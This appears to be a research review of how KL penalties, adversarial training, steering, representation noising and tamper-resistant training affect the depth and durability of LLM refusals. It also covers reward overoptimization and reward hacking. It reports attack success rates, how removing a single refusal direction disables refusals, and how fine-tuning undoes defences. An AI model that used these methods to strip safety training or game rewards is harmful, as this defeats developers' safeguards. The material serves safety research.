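The table compares the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct with two versions trained with the KL penalty. Refusal training makes refusals more likely and harmful answers less likely. The adversarial version adds perturbations to the input embeddings and to the later activations. The first column of figures averages six kinds of test, including plain requests.

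| Model | Attacks succeeding, % | Supplied openings succeeding, % | MMLU, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.6 | 48.8 | 63.8 |
| Refusal training | 6.0 | 13.5 | 63.9 |
| With adversarial perturbations | 1.8 | 6.8 | 61.3 |

Both trained versions still complied with nearly all harmless requests. So training can greatly increase token depth under a KL penalty that applies only to harmless conversations. Most of that gain came from refusal training, though, before anyone perturbed the activations. The adversarial version lost 2.5 points on MMLU. It also combined two kinds of perturbation, so the Llama-3 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the deeper one.

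Sheshadri and colleagues also tested a form of durability. They removed hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from a 7-billion-parameter model, then retrained it briefly on a very small sample of the removed material. The model regained an average of 59.9% of what it had lost if the removal had used latent adversarial training, and 74.7% if it hadn't. That is some improvement, but the removal isn't durable if the model can regain more than half of the knowledge so easily. Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support, but don't confirm, the idea that latent adversarial training removes the internal machinery behind unwanted behaviour.

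### Minimizing KL while steering the model

A developer can also change activations while the model is running, by adding a fixed vector to them. This is called steering. A vector that represents the difference between refusing and complying makes the model more cautious, but it also makes ordinary answers worse. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, propose training the model in advance to tolerate the vector. Their method, KL-then-steer, minimizes

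$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x;\, v)\ \|\ \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

on harmless prompts $x$. Here $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x; v)$ is the trained model with vector $v$ added to its activations, and $\pi_0$ is the original model without steering. The vectors vary in strength and represent concepts such as crime or anger. On one training batch in eight, the software adds no vector, which helps the unsteered model keep its abilities.

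The loss keeps the outputs on harmless prompts steady while steering shifts the activations and the weights adapt to compensate. The model could learn to ignore steering on all prompts, which would defeat the purpose, but steering kept its effect on harmful prompts. Stickland and colleagues attribute this to how little harmful prompts resemble the training prompts.

The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. DPO is the preference training described earlier, here on data about harmlessness and general helpfulness.

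| Model | Steering strength | Jailbreaks succeeding, % | Supplied openings succeeding, % | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3 | 92 | 6.53 |
| Original | 0.5 | 19.3 | 86 | 6.05 |
| KL-then-steer | 0.5 | 17.7 | 88 | 6.43 |
| Original | 0.75 | 17.6 | 74 | 4.67 |
| KL-then-steer | 0.75 | 17.6 | 74 | 5.17 |
| DPO | 0 | 14.3 | 78 | 6.43 |
| KL-then-steer with DPO | 0.125 | 13.5 | 76 | 6.30 |

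At a steering strength of 0.5, the training recovered most of the quality lost to steering. But the safety gains were small, and token depth barely improved unless the steering was strong enough to damage the model's answers. DPO alone gave most of the safety of the combined method. KL-then-steer is therefore better evidence that developers can train away spillover than that internal change makes a model robust. Stickland and colleagues advise against relying on steering where failures must be close to zero.

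### Making harmful fine-tuning harder

The methods above mainly target attacks on a model whose weights stay the same. Representation noising targets durability instead. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, train a model on the loss

$$L = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The stability term is the ordinary training loss on harmless text, which preserves the model's abilities. The ascent term is the same loss on harmful text with a minus sign, so training makes the model worse at predicting that text. The noise term measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise, and training reduces that distance. In theory, this distance is a KL divergence between distributions of activations, not outputs, but the software uses a substitute that is easier to estimate.

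The method aims to remove information about harmful text from the activations, so that an attacker would have to rebuild the representations before the model could use them. On harmful text, the training moves both the activations and the outputs far from where they started. On harmless text, the stability term preserves only prediction quality, with no KL penalty tying the model to its earlier distribution.

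In the first tests, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned several versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10,000 harmful examples and scored the harmfulness of their answers from 0 to 1. The original model reached 0.74 and a version with extra refusal training reached 0.76, so the extra training did not make the model more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. A version trained with the full method reached only 0.12, compared with 0.70 for a version trained without the noise term. The model trained with the full method scored 45% on MMLU, compared with 46% for the original, and could still learn harmless tasks normally.

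The versions trained with and without the noise term both learned to predict harmful text badly, but only the one whose activations had also changed resisted this attack. This agrees with the relearning results of Lee and colleagues, in which a large change in outputs gave little protection.

Rosati and colleagues argue that the protection depends on changing layers throughout the network. When they froze roughly the first ten layers during training, the score after the attack rose to 0.73, about the same as with no defence. When they froze layers 20 to 31, the score was 0.13, almost the same as with no layers frozen. Freezing the last layer alone gave 0.67, which is odd because layers 20 to 31 should include it. This one result suggests that the method is sensitive to details of training, though it doesn't refute their account.

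The method did not improve the model's resistance to attacks that leave the weights unchanged, so it added durability but not token depth. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that its protection also failed against stronger fine-tuning and against harmful data that differed from the data used to build the defence.

Tamper-resistant training (TAR) has the same goal. It simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and updates the model so that the attacks fail. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reported safeguards that survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning while preserving the model's harmless abilities.

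### Which durability claims survived

Neither claim has held up well. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) describes a re-evaluation by Qi and others that overturned the original conclusions for both representation noising and TAR by repeating the tests with different random seeds or ordinary changes to the training set-up. The paper also points out a basic weakness of such tests, that the attacker decides how long to train. A defence that holds for a fixed number of steps may have held only because the attack stopped too soon.

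In *TamperBench*, the broadest test so far, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering. For each pair of model and attack, they searched for the most damaging settings. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 and counted only attacks after which the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The models included versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct defended with circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and TAR.

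Every model reached a score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended Llama reached 0.88. TAR lowered that worst case by 0.12, but the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Most of this gap came from wrong answers, and some from answers in the wrong format. TAR therefore made the model somewhat more resistant to attack but much worse at harmless questions, contrary to what its designers had reported.

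The defences did better against weak attacks. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 steps with 2% harmful data and tuned a variant of TAR against that attack, the score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 0.39 to 0.22. Another defence, Booster, lowered the score for Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Both were largely ineffective against the full-strength attack. These methods may still help against accidental damage or a casual attacker, but not against a persistent attacker who has the weights.

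The same tests give little evidence that moving further from the pretrained model makes safety durable. After tampering, the Qwen3 chat models were usually somewhat less harmful than their base versions. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the average harmfulness score was 0.76 for the chat version and 0.84 for the base. The Llama-3 chat models were usually more harmful than their base versions, apparently because they wrote better answers once they stopped refusing.

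These evaluations mostly concern tampering, so they don't cancel the gains that circuit breakers and latent adversarial training showed when attackers could only write text. The stronger claim, that changing the representations after pretraining makes safety hard to remove, did not hold up. Filtering the pretraining data may do better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on filtered data appear to resist more adversarial fine-tuning than earlier studies had tested, though the comparison is rough because the studies used different models and data. Filtering also doesn't require moving a model away from a pretrained distribution.

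### Refusal may be internally simple

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports a finding that seems in tension with these efforts to change representations throughout a network. In each of 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, a single direction in the activations was necessary and sufficient for refusal. Removing it largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, while adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, such as a request to list the health benefits of yoga.

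Activations in these models have thousands of dimensions, so safety training had apparently made refusal depend on a very small part of the computation. That would help explain why the training is so easy to undo. It is also a reason not to measure safety by the size of an internal change, since a small change along the right direction can matter more than a large one elsewhere.

A model without the refusal direction also kept most of its other abilities, so its answers to harmless prompts could stay fairly close to the original model's even though it had lost its safety.

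*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of requests that were unsafe, unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Each category had its own direction, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The directions therefore seem to share a common core.

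*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a clearer exception in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, where no single direction controlled refusal. The best candidate coherently reversed only 4% of refusals on held-out requests. Refusal can therefore be spread more widely than Arditi and colleagues found, though this doesn't show that GPT-OSS is harder to fine-tune into compliance.

### Different training, different internal computations

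If refusal is thin in some models and spread out in others, the training method may be one reason. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested this by training the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning on safe answers. The second added written reasoning about whether the request was harmful. The third was ORPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers and, unlike RLHF or DPO, uses no reference model.

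The researchers computed a refusal direction at each layer of every trained model and compared these directions across models. All three methods (plain fine-tuning, ORPO and reasoning-based training) turned the direction away from the base model's, by different amounts. In all three model families, the directions from plain fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from reasoning-based training. In Llama and Qwen, the signal along the direction peaked in the middle layers under plain fine-tuning and ORPO, but rose gradually through the network under reasoning-based training.

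Nguyen and colleagues then measured which components caused refusals by copying activations between runs on harmful and harmless prompts. The results depended as much on the base model as on the training method. In Llama, after plain fine-tuning, the largest effect was in one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, while ORPO spread the effect over many of the blocks that process each token separately. In Qwen, those blocks had the largest effect under all three methods.

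The table gives the percentage of disguised harmful requests that succeeded on WildJailbreak and the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests refused on XSTest.

| Model and measure | Base | Fine-tuning | With reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, attacks succeeding | 55.5 | 47.8 | 45.3 | 21.8 |
| Llama, harmless requests refused | 6.0 | 59.6 | 42.8 | 34.4 |
| Gemma, attacks succeeding | 59.1 | 44.2 | 38.6 | 3.4 |
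| Gemma, harmless requests refused | 0.4 | 36.0 | 0.8 | 31.6 |
| Qwen, attacks succeeding | 51.2 | 35.3 | 36.6 | 18.8 |
| Qwen, harmless requests refused | 17.2 | 62.4 | 24.0 | 32.0 |

ORPO gave the strongest protection in every model family. For Gemma it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 0.4% to 31.6%, which implies a divergence from the base model of at least 1.12 nats on those prompts. Reasoning-based training gave much weaker protection, and the change in Gemma's refusals implies a divergence of at least 0.002 nats. The true divergence is surely much larger, because the trained model also writes out reasoning that the base model wouldn't.

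These results don't establish that ORPO was more robust because it was free to move further. The training data also differed, since the plain and reasoning-based versions trained on 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, while ORPO trained on 11,179 pairs from the safety dataset alone. Neither ORPO nor plain fine-tuning had a KL penalty, yet plain fine-tuning protected the models much less and caused even more unnecessary refusals. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure KL divergence or fine-tune the models further, so the experiment can't show whether the internal differences are related to how far the models moved or how durable their safety training was.

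They did test whether refusal could be strengthened internally without harming other abilities. Steering the plainly fine-tuned Llama towards refusal cut its accuracy on a sample of MMLU questions from 35.5% to 16.5%, and doubling the steering strength cut it to zero. Gemma, with the same kind of training, stayed between 53% and 55% when steered. The same nominal strength may be a stronger intervention in one model than in another, but the contrast is large. A method that changes refusal internally without changing harmless answers may work in Gemma but fail in Llama.

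## What follows for the KL penalty and the choice of reference model

If deep refusal adds little aggregate KL, developers can keep the KL penalty. If it requires large divergence, they might loosen the penalty, although Young prefers adding a recovery term to the objective. The case for loosening assumes that the penalty stops models from refusing, and whether it does depends on the size of the reward. If robustness depends on internal change, developers should constrain something other than outputs, or start from different weights.

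### When the penalty blocks refusal

Suppose every safe answer to a prompt earns $\Delta$ more reward than every harmful one. At the RLHF optimum, the odds of a harmful answer are then the reference model's odds multiplied by $e^{-\Delta/\beta}$. To cut the harmful share from $p_0$ to $p$, the reward gap must be

$$\Delta = \beta\left[\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful output on 68.6% of Qi and colleagues' instructions. Cutting that rate to 0.1% takes a gap of about $7.7\beta$, which is 0.77 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.0077 at $\beta = 0.001$. Harder prompts need a somewhat larger gap, such as $10.5\beta$ for a prompt that the reference model answers harmfully 97.2% of the time. Raising the rate of recovery after a supplied harmful opening from 0.1% to 99% takes a gap of $11.5\beta$.

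These are small gaps for a typical reward model. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, give the usual training loss, which treats the difference between two scores as the log-odds that a person prefers the first response. On that scale, a gap of 0.77 means that people prefer the refusal 68% of the time, and a gap of 1.15 means 76%. Labelers who care about safety would presumably agree more often than that. (Developers often rescale rewards, so the same $\beta$ can be strict in one system and lax in another.)

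An ordinary KL penalty therefore rarely prevents refusal on prompts that appear in training. A hard cap on divergence can prevent it, because even a very large reward can't move the model past the cap. The calculation also doesn't cover positions where the harm score gives no gradient, or harmful openings that the model never writes in training, where neither the reward nor the penalty has any effect.

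The reward gap can also have the wrong sign. Ivison and colleagues used DPO to train Tülu 2 13B, an open chat model, on 14 sets of preference data. Training on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences, raised the model's safety score from 91.8 to 93.1, while training on 2024 data from Chatbot Arena, where volunteers compare models' answers, lowered it to 58.1. The researchers suggest that the volunteers generally preferred more toxic answers. With preferences like these, a weaker penalty would let the model move further in the wrong direction.

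In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) blame the penalty more directly. They point out that any harmful answer the reference model can give remains possible in the trained model, even at the exact optimum. But the probability can be tiny. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward gap of 1 would leave base Llama harmful about once in 10,000 responses, and a gap of 2 about once in 220 million. Dropping the penalty wouldn't make harmful answers impossible either, since a language model gives every token some probability. Once in 10,000 is still too often if an attacker can sample freely, but a larger reward gap or a smaller $\beta$ would fix that.

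### What a weaker penalty risks

The classic evidence on overoptimization comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They replaced expensive human judgments with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and used its labels on 100,000 pairs of responses to train and test smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

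The gold score rose at first and then fell as the trained model moved further from its starting point. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the reinforcement learning runs fitted

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The curve peaks where $\ln d = a/b - 1$. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores.

When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy score without improving the gold score. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. If it holds generally, a developer could loosen the penalty and stop training early instead, but would need a trustworthy measure of quality to know when to stop.

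We should not expect one safe number of nats to apply to every method. Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Its divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 10 nats for the best of 60,000. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence for comparable optimization. Gao and colleagues note that a change unrelated to the reward can add divergence without affecting either score, while a small, targeted change can alter behavior substantially.

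Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve describes DPO and similar methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. A developer also can't use the 2022 work to calculate a stopping point from the amount of preference data, because it identified no explicit law for doing so, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out.

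### How far a model moves, and in which direction

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) distinguish how far a model moves from the direction it moves in. They trained the small model Pythia 1B to summarize Reddit posts, again with a larger reward model as the gold standard. Their baseline was Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that scores each response by its reward minus the average for its group. Training then makes responses with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

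An error in the proxy can flip that sign, so that training reinforces a bad response. Their method, SignCert-PO, estimates how easily this could happen. For response $j$, let $A_j$ be its reward minus the group average, $h_j$ the reward model's final internal representation of it, and $\bar h$ the group's average representation. The smallest change to the reward model's last layer that would flip the sign of $A_j$ has size

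$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}$$

The method multiplies each response's contribution by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is a threshold set from the current batch. This reduces the contribution of responses with fragile signs and reverses the contribution of the most fragile ones.

Ono and colleagues describe the KL penalty as controlling how far the model moves and their method, SignCert-PO, as controlling which directions it takes. With a penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.01$, the Dr. GRPO model beat human-written summaries 55.8% of the time at its best point in training but only 21.0% at the end. SignCert-PO finished at 60.0%, so most of its advantage came from avoiding the late collapse. At $\beta = 0.001$, the gold score collapsed with either method, so SignCert-PO still needed the penalty. A stronger penalty kept the Dr. GRPO model closer to its starting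 point, but its gold score never reached SignCert-PO's peak.

SignCert-PO's advantage varied between models, and on Qwen2.5 1.5B it scored 66.0%, slightly below Dr. GRPO's 66.9%. The experiments covered summaries and general instructions, so they don't show that the method would improve refusal.

The Dr. GRPO run reached its best gold score at around 100 nats from the supervised fine-tuned model, with summaries of at most 53 tokens. As a rough comparison, making base Llama always safe on plain harmful requests takes about 1.2 nats per prompt, and making it recover from a supplied opening takes about 6.8. The gold score could peak at a much smaller distance with a safety reward, but there is no evidence here that a developer has to accept heavy overoptimization to get reliable refusal.

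### When a small divergence is no protection

A tight KL penalty isn't always enough. Kwa and colleagues proved that heavy-tailed reward errors can ruin training with almost no divergence from the reference model. Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives a score of 1,000 to a response that the reference model writes once in a million times. Making that response a thousand times more common raises the average reward by about 1 and adds only 0.006 nats of divergence. If the mistaken score is a million and the response occurs once in a trillion times, the same gain requires only about 0.00001 nats. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is negligible in both cases.

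Kwa and colleagues searched for such responses in a real reward model, Starling 7B, by optimizing token sequences for a high score. The best sequence they found was extremely improbable under Llama-2-7B-Chat. A model that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from Llama and would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, so exploiting this particular failure would require a large divergence for little gain.

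They also prove that weakening the penalty towards zero raises the optimal model's true quality without limit if quality has no upper limit and the reward model's errors have light tails and are independent of quality. They doubt that real errors are independent of quality. A developer can avoid the heavy-tailed failure by using a bounded reward, such as a safety classifier's score between 0 and 1, but the classifier can still make ordinary mistakes, such as passing harmful answers.

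Cohen and colleagues identify a problem with the reference model itself. They study an ideal imitator that learns from the actions of trusted people. It combines the predictions of all possible computer programs, giving more weight to short programs and to those that fit the data. For any program that describes the trusted people, another acts the same way until some unprecedented event and then tries to maximize reward. Both programs fit the past data equally well, so the second keeps its share of the weight.

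Each extra bit of code halves the second program's share. If that program needs 20 more bits, a policy that starts pursuing reward after the event is at most about 14 nats from the imitator, however long it continues, even though the trusted people might never have behaved that way.

More training data hardly helps. It covers some simple events that had never happened before, but Cohen and colleagues prove that simple events keep happening for the first time. Their theorem concerns an idealized imitator and a very capable agent, and they say that current systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way. They propose a reference model that asks for help when it is uncertain, but no practical version exists yet. For now, their argument is a reason not to treat a small divergence from a pretrained model as a guarantee of good behavior in unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't show that the penalty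 prevents refusal.

### Choosing a safer reference

Refusal requires a smaller reward gap when the reference model is safer. Latif and colleagues measured how often successive versions of OLMo 3 7B gave unsafe answers to harmful requests. On the SORRY-Bench test, the rate was 39.0% for the base model, 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning for the Instruct version, and 3.9% after all training. On the AILuminate test, the rates were 35.4%, 4.8% and 9.8%.

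For an average prompt on SORRY-Bench, reducing the unsafe rate to 0.1% would require a reward gap of $6.5\beta$ with the base model as the reference, but $3.4\beta$ with the fine-tuned model. The final model was less safe than the fine-tuned model on both tests. A KL penalty that used the fine-tuned model as the reference would have tended to preserve its safety, whereas one that used the base model would have pulled towards much less safe behavior. The stages used different data and objectives, so the figures don't show how much of the later loss of safety a penalty would have prevented.

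Su and colleagues change the reference only on harmful prompts. For each one, their method, E-RLHF, computes the reference probabilities from a safer version of the prompt. The simplest version adds a sentence asking for a response that follows community guidelines and ethical standards. The trained model still sees the original prompt. If $x$ is the original prompt and $x_s$ the safer one, the objective on that prompt is

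$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_s)\big)$$

Expanding the divergence shows that this is the ordinary objective with an extra reward for each response:

$$\beta \ln \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x_s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

A response gets a bonus if asking for safety in the prompt makes it more likely, and a penalty if it makes it less likely. If the added sentence cut the reference model's share of harmful responses from 68.6% to 10%, the reward gap needed to bring the trained model's share down to 0.1% would fall from $7.7\beta$ to $4.7\beta$. The bonus grows with $\beta$, so the added sentence is more useful when the KL penalty is stronger.

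They tested a DPO version of the method. The table gives the average percentage of attacks that succeeded on two sets of harmful requests, along with the MT-Bench score.

| Model | HarmBench attacks | AdvBench attacks | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 44.47 | 40.09 | 6.3 |
| Ordinary DPO | 42.00 | 28.40 | 6.8 |
| DPO with the safer reference | 36.95 | 20.89 | 6.6 |

The safer reference helped against all eleven kinds of attack on HarmBench, though on average more than a third of attacks still succeeded. Adding the safety sentence to harmless prompts too made the model less safe, so the method depends on identifying harmful prompts correctly. None of the attacks supplied the beginning of the model's answer, and Su and colleagues didn't report testing the model after further fine-tuning, so the results don't show a gain in token depth or durability.

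A developer can also change the pretrained distribution by filtering or curating its training data. If a new data mixture lowered the base model's harmful share from 68.6% to 20%, the closest always-safe model would be 0.22 nats away instead of 1.16, though the final behavior could be the same. How far a safe model is from the pretrained distribution therefore depends partly on the pretraining data.

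Filtering does more for durability if it removes knowledge that an attacker would have to teach again. The results in *Deep Ignorance* suggest this. But Rosati and colleagues found that rescaling the weights can reverse such comparisons. A model that lacks dangerous knowledge may still try to fulfill harmful requests, so filtering doesn't replace refusal training.

### Penalties that apply unevenly

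Instead of changing the reference model, a developer can vary the strength of the penalty. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) does this during later fine-tuning by adding a KL term that concentrates on tokens important for safety and leaves the rest freer to change. Latif and colleagues also cite a method that varies the constraint with the estimated safety risk. Like Qi and colleagues' constrained objective, these methods work only if whoever does the fine-tuning uses them.

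They also penalize change most where safety matters, which is right for preserving safe behavior. A developer teaching an unsafe model to refuse should instead allow change there and penalize it on harmless prompts.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) compares a KL penalty on a model's outputs with a penalty on changes to selected internal features. Both are used to reduce emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave more broadly. Across six fine-tuning domains, with KL penalties of up to 1, the KL penalty typically interfered more with learning the intended task for a similar reduction in misalignment. This favors constraining the relevant internal features, at least when a developer can identify them.

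### Anchoring the weights

Latif and colleagues' experiment on VibeThinker-3B is tempting evidence that a penalty on weights works better than a KL penalty. Their best method combined evolution strategies, which test random changes to the weights, with a pull back towards the starting weights:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,\hat g_t - \eta\lambda\,(\theta_t - \theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting weights, $\hat g_t$ is the direction estimated from the random tests, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the pull back toward $\theta_0$. With the paper's settings, each step undid 0.5% of the accumulated change. This method cut the unsafe rate by more than a third, while GRPO with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.04$ hardly changed it. The anchored model scored 92.5% on the mathematics test, half a percentage point below the starting model.

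The KL penalty probably wasn't what held GRPO back. Rewards ran from 0 for a fully harmful answer to 1 for a clean refusal. With that gap, $\beta = 0.04$ and a starting unsafe rate of 15.4%, the optimal policy under the standard penalty would almost never give an unsafe response. The training code used the k3 formula as a loss, which reverses the direction of the KL divergence, but even then the optimal policy's unsafe rate would be only about 0.6%.

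Latif and colleagues suggest a different explanation. With the safety instruction in every training prompt, all eight responses to a prompt could be equally good refusals. GRPO learns only from differences in reward among responses to the same prompt, so such prompts would provide no reward signal. The researchers didn't measure how often this happened. But the GRPO run had the highest average reward during training, 0.855 compared with about 0.79 for the other two runs, and its gains did not carry over when they removed the instruction.

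The comparison was also uneven because GRPO trained on 1,000 prompts and 19,200 responses, while the evolution strategies used 30 prompts and 90,000 responses. Each method had one training run, and the same Claude model supplied the rewards and judged the final test. Latif and colleagues had already evaluated earlier versions on the same 200 test prompts. In two further evaluations that used the most likely token at every step, GRPO's unsafe rate was 3.0 points above the starting model's in one and 5.5 points below it in the other.

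The comparison between evolution strategies with and without the anchor is much cleaner, because only $\lambda$ differed. The anchor lowered the unsafe rate by 3.8 percentage points, with an interval of 1.6 to 6.1. In this one case, pulling the model back towards its starting weights made the safety training work better. Latif and colleagues suggest that the anchor helped by preserving the internal direction associated with refusal, but they didn't test this. They also didn't measure how far either model's weights ended up from their starting values, or test either model's durability under further fine-tuning.
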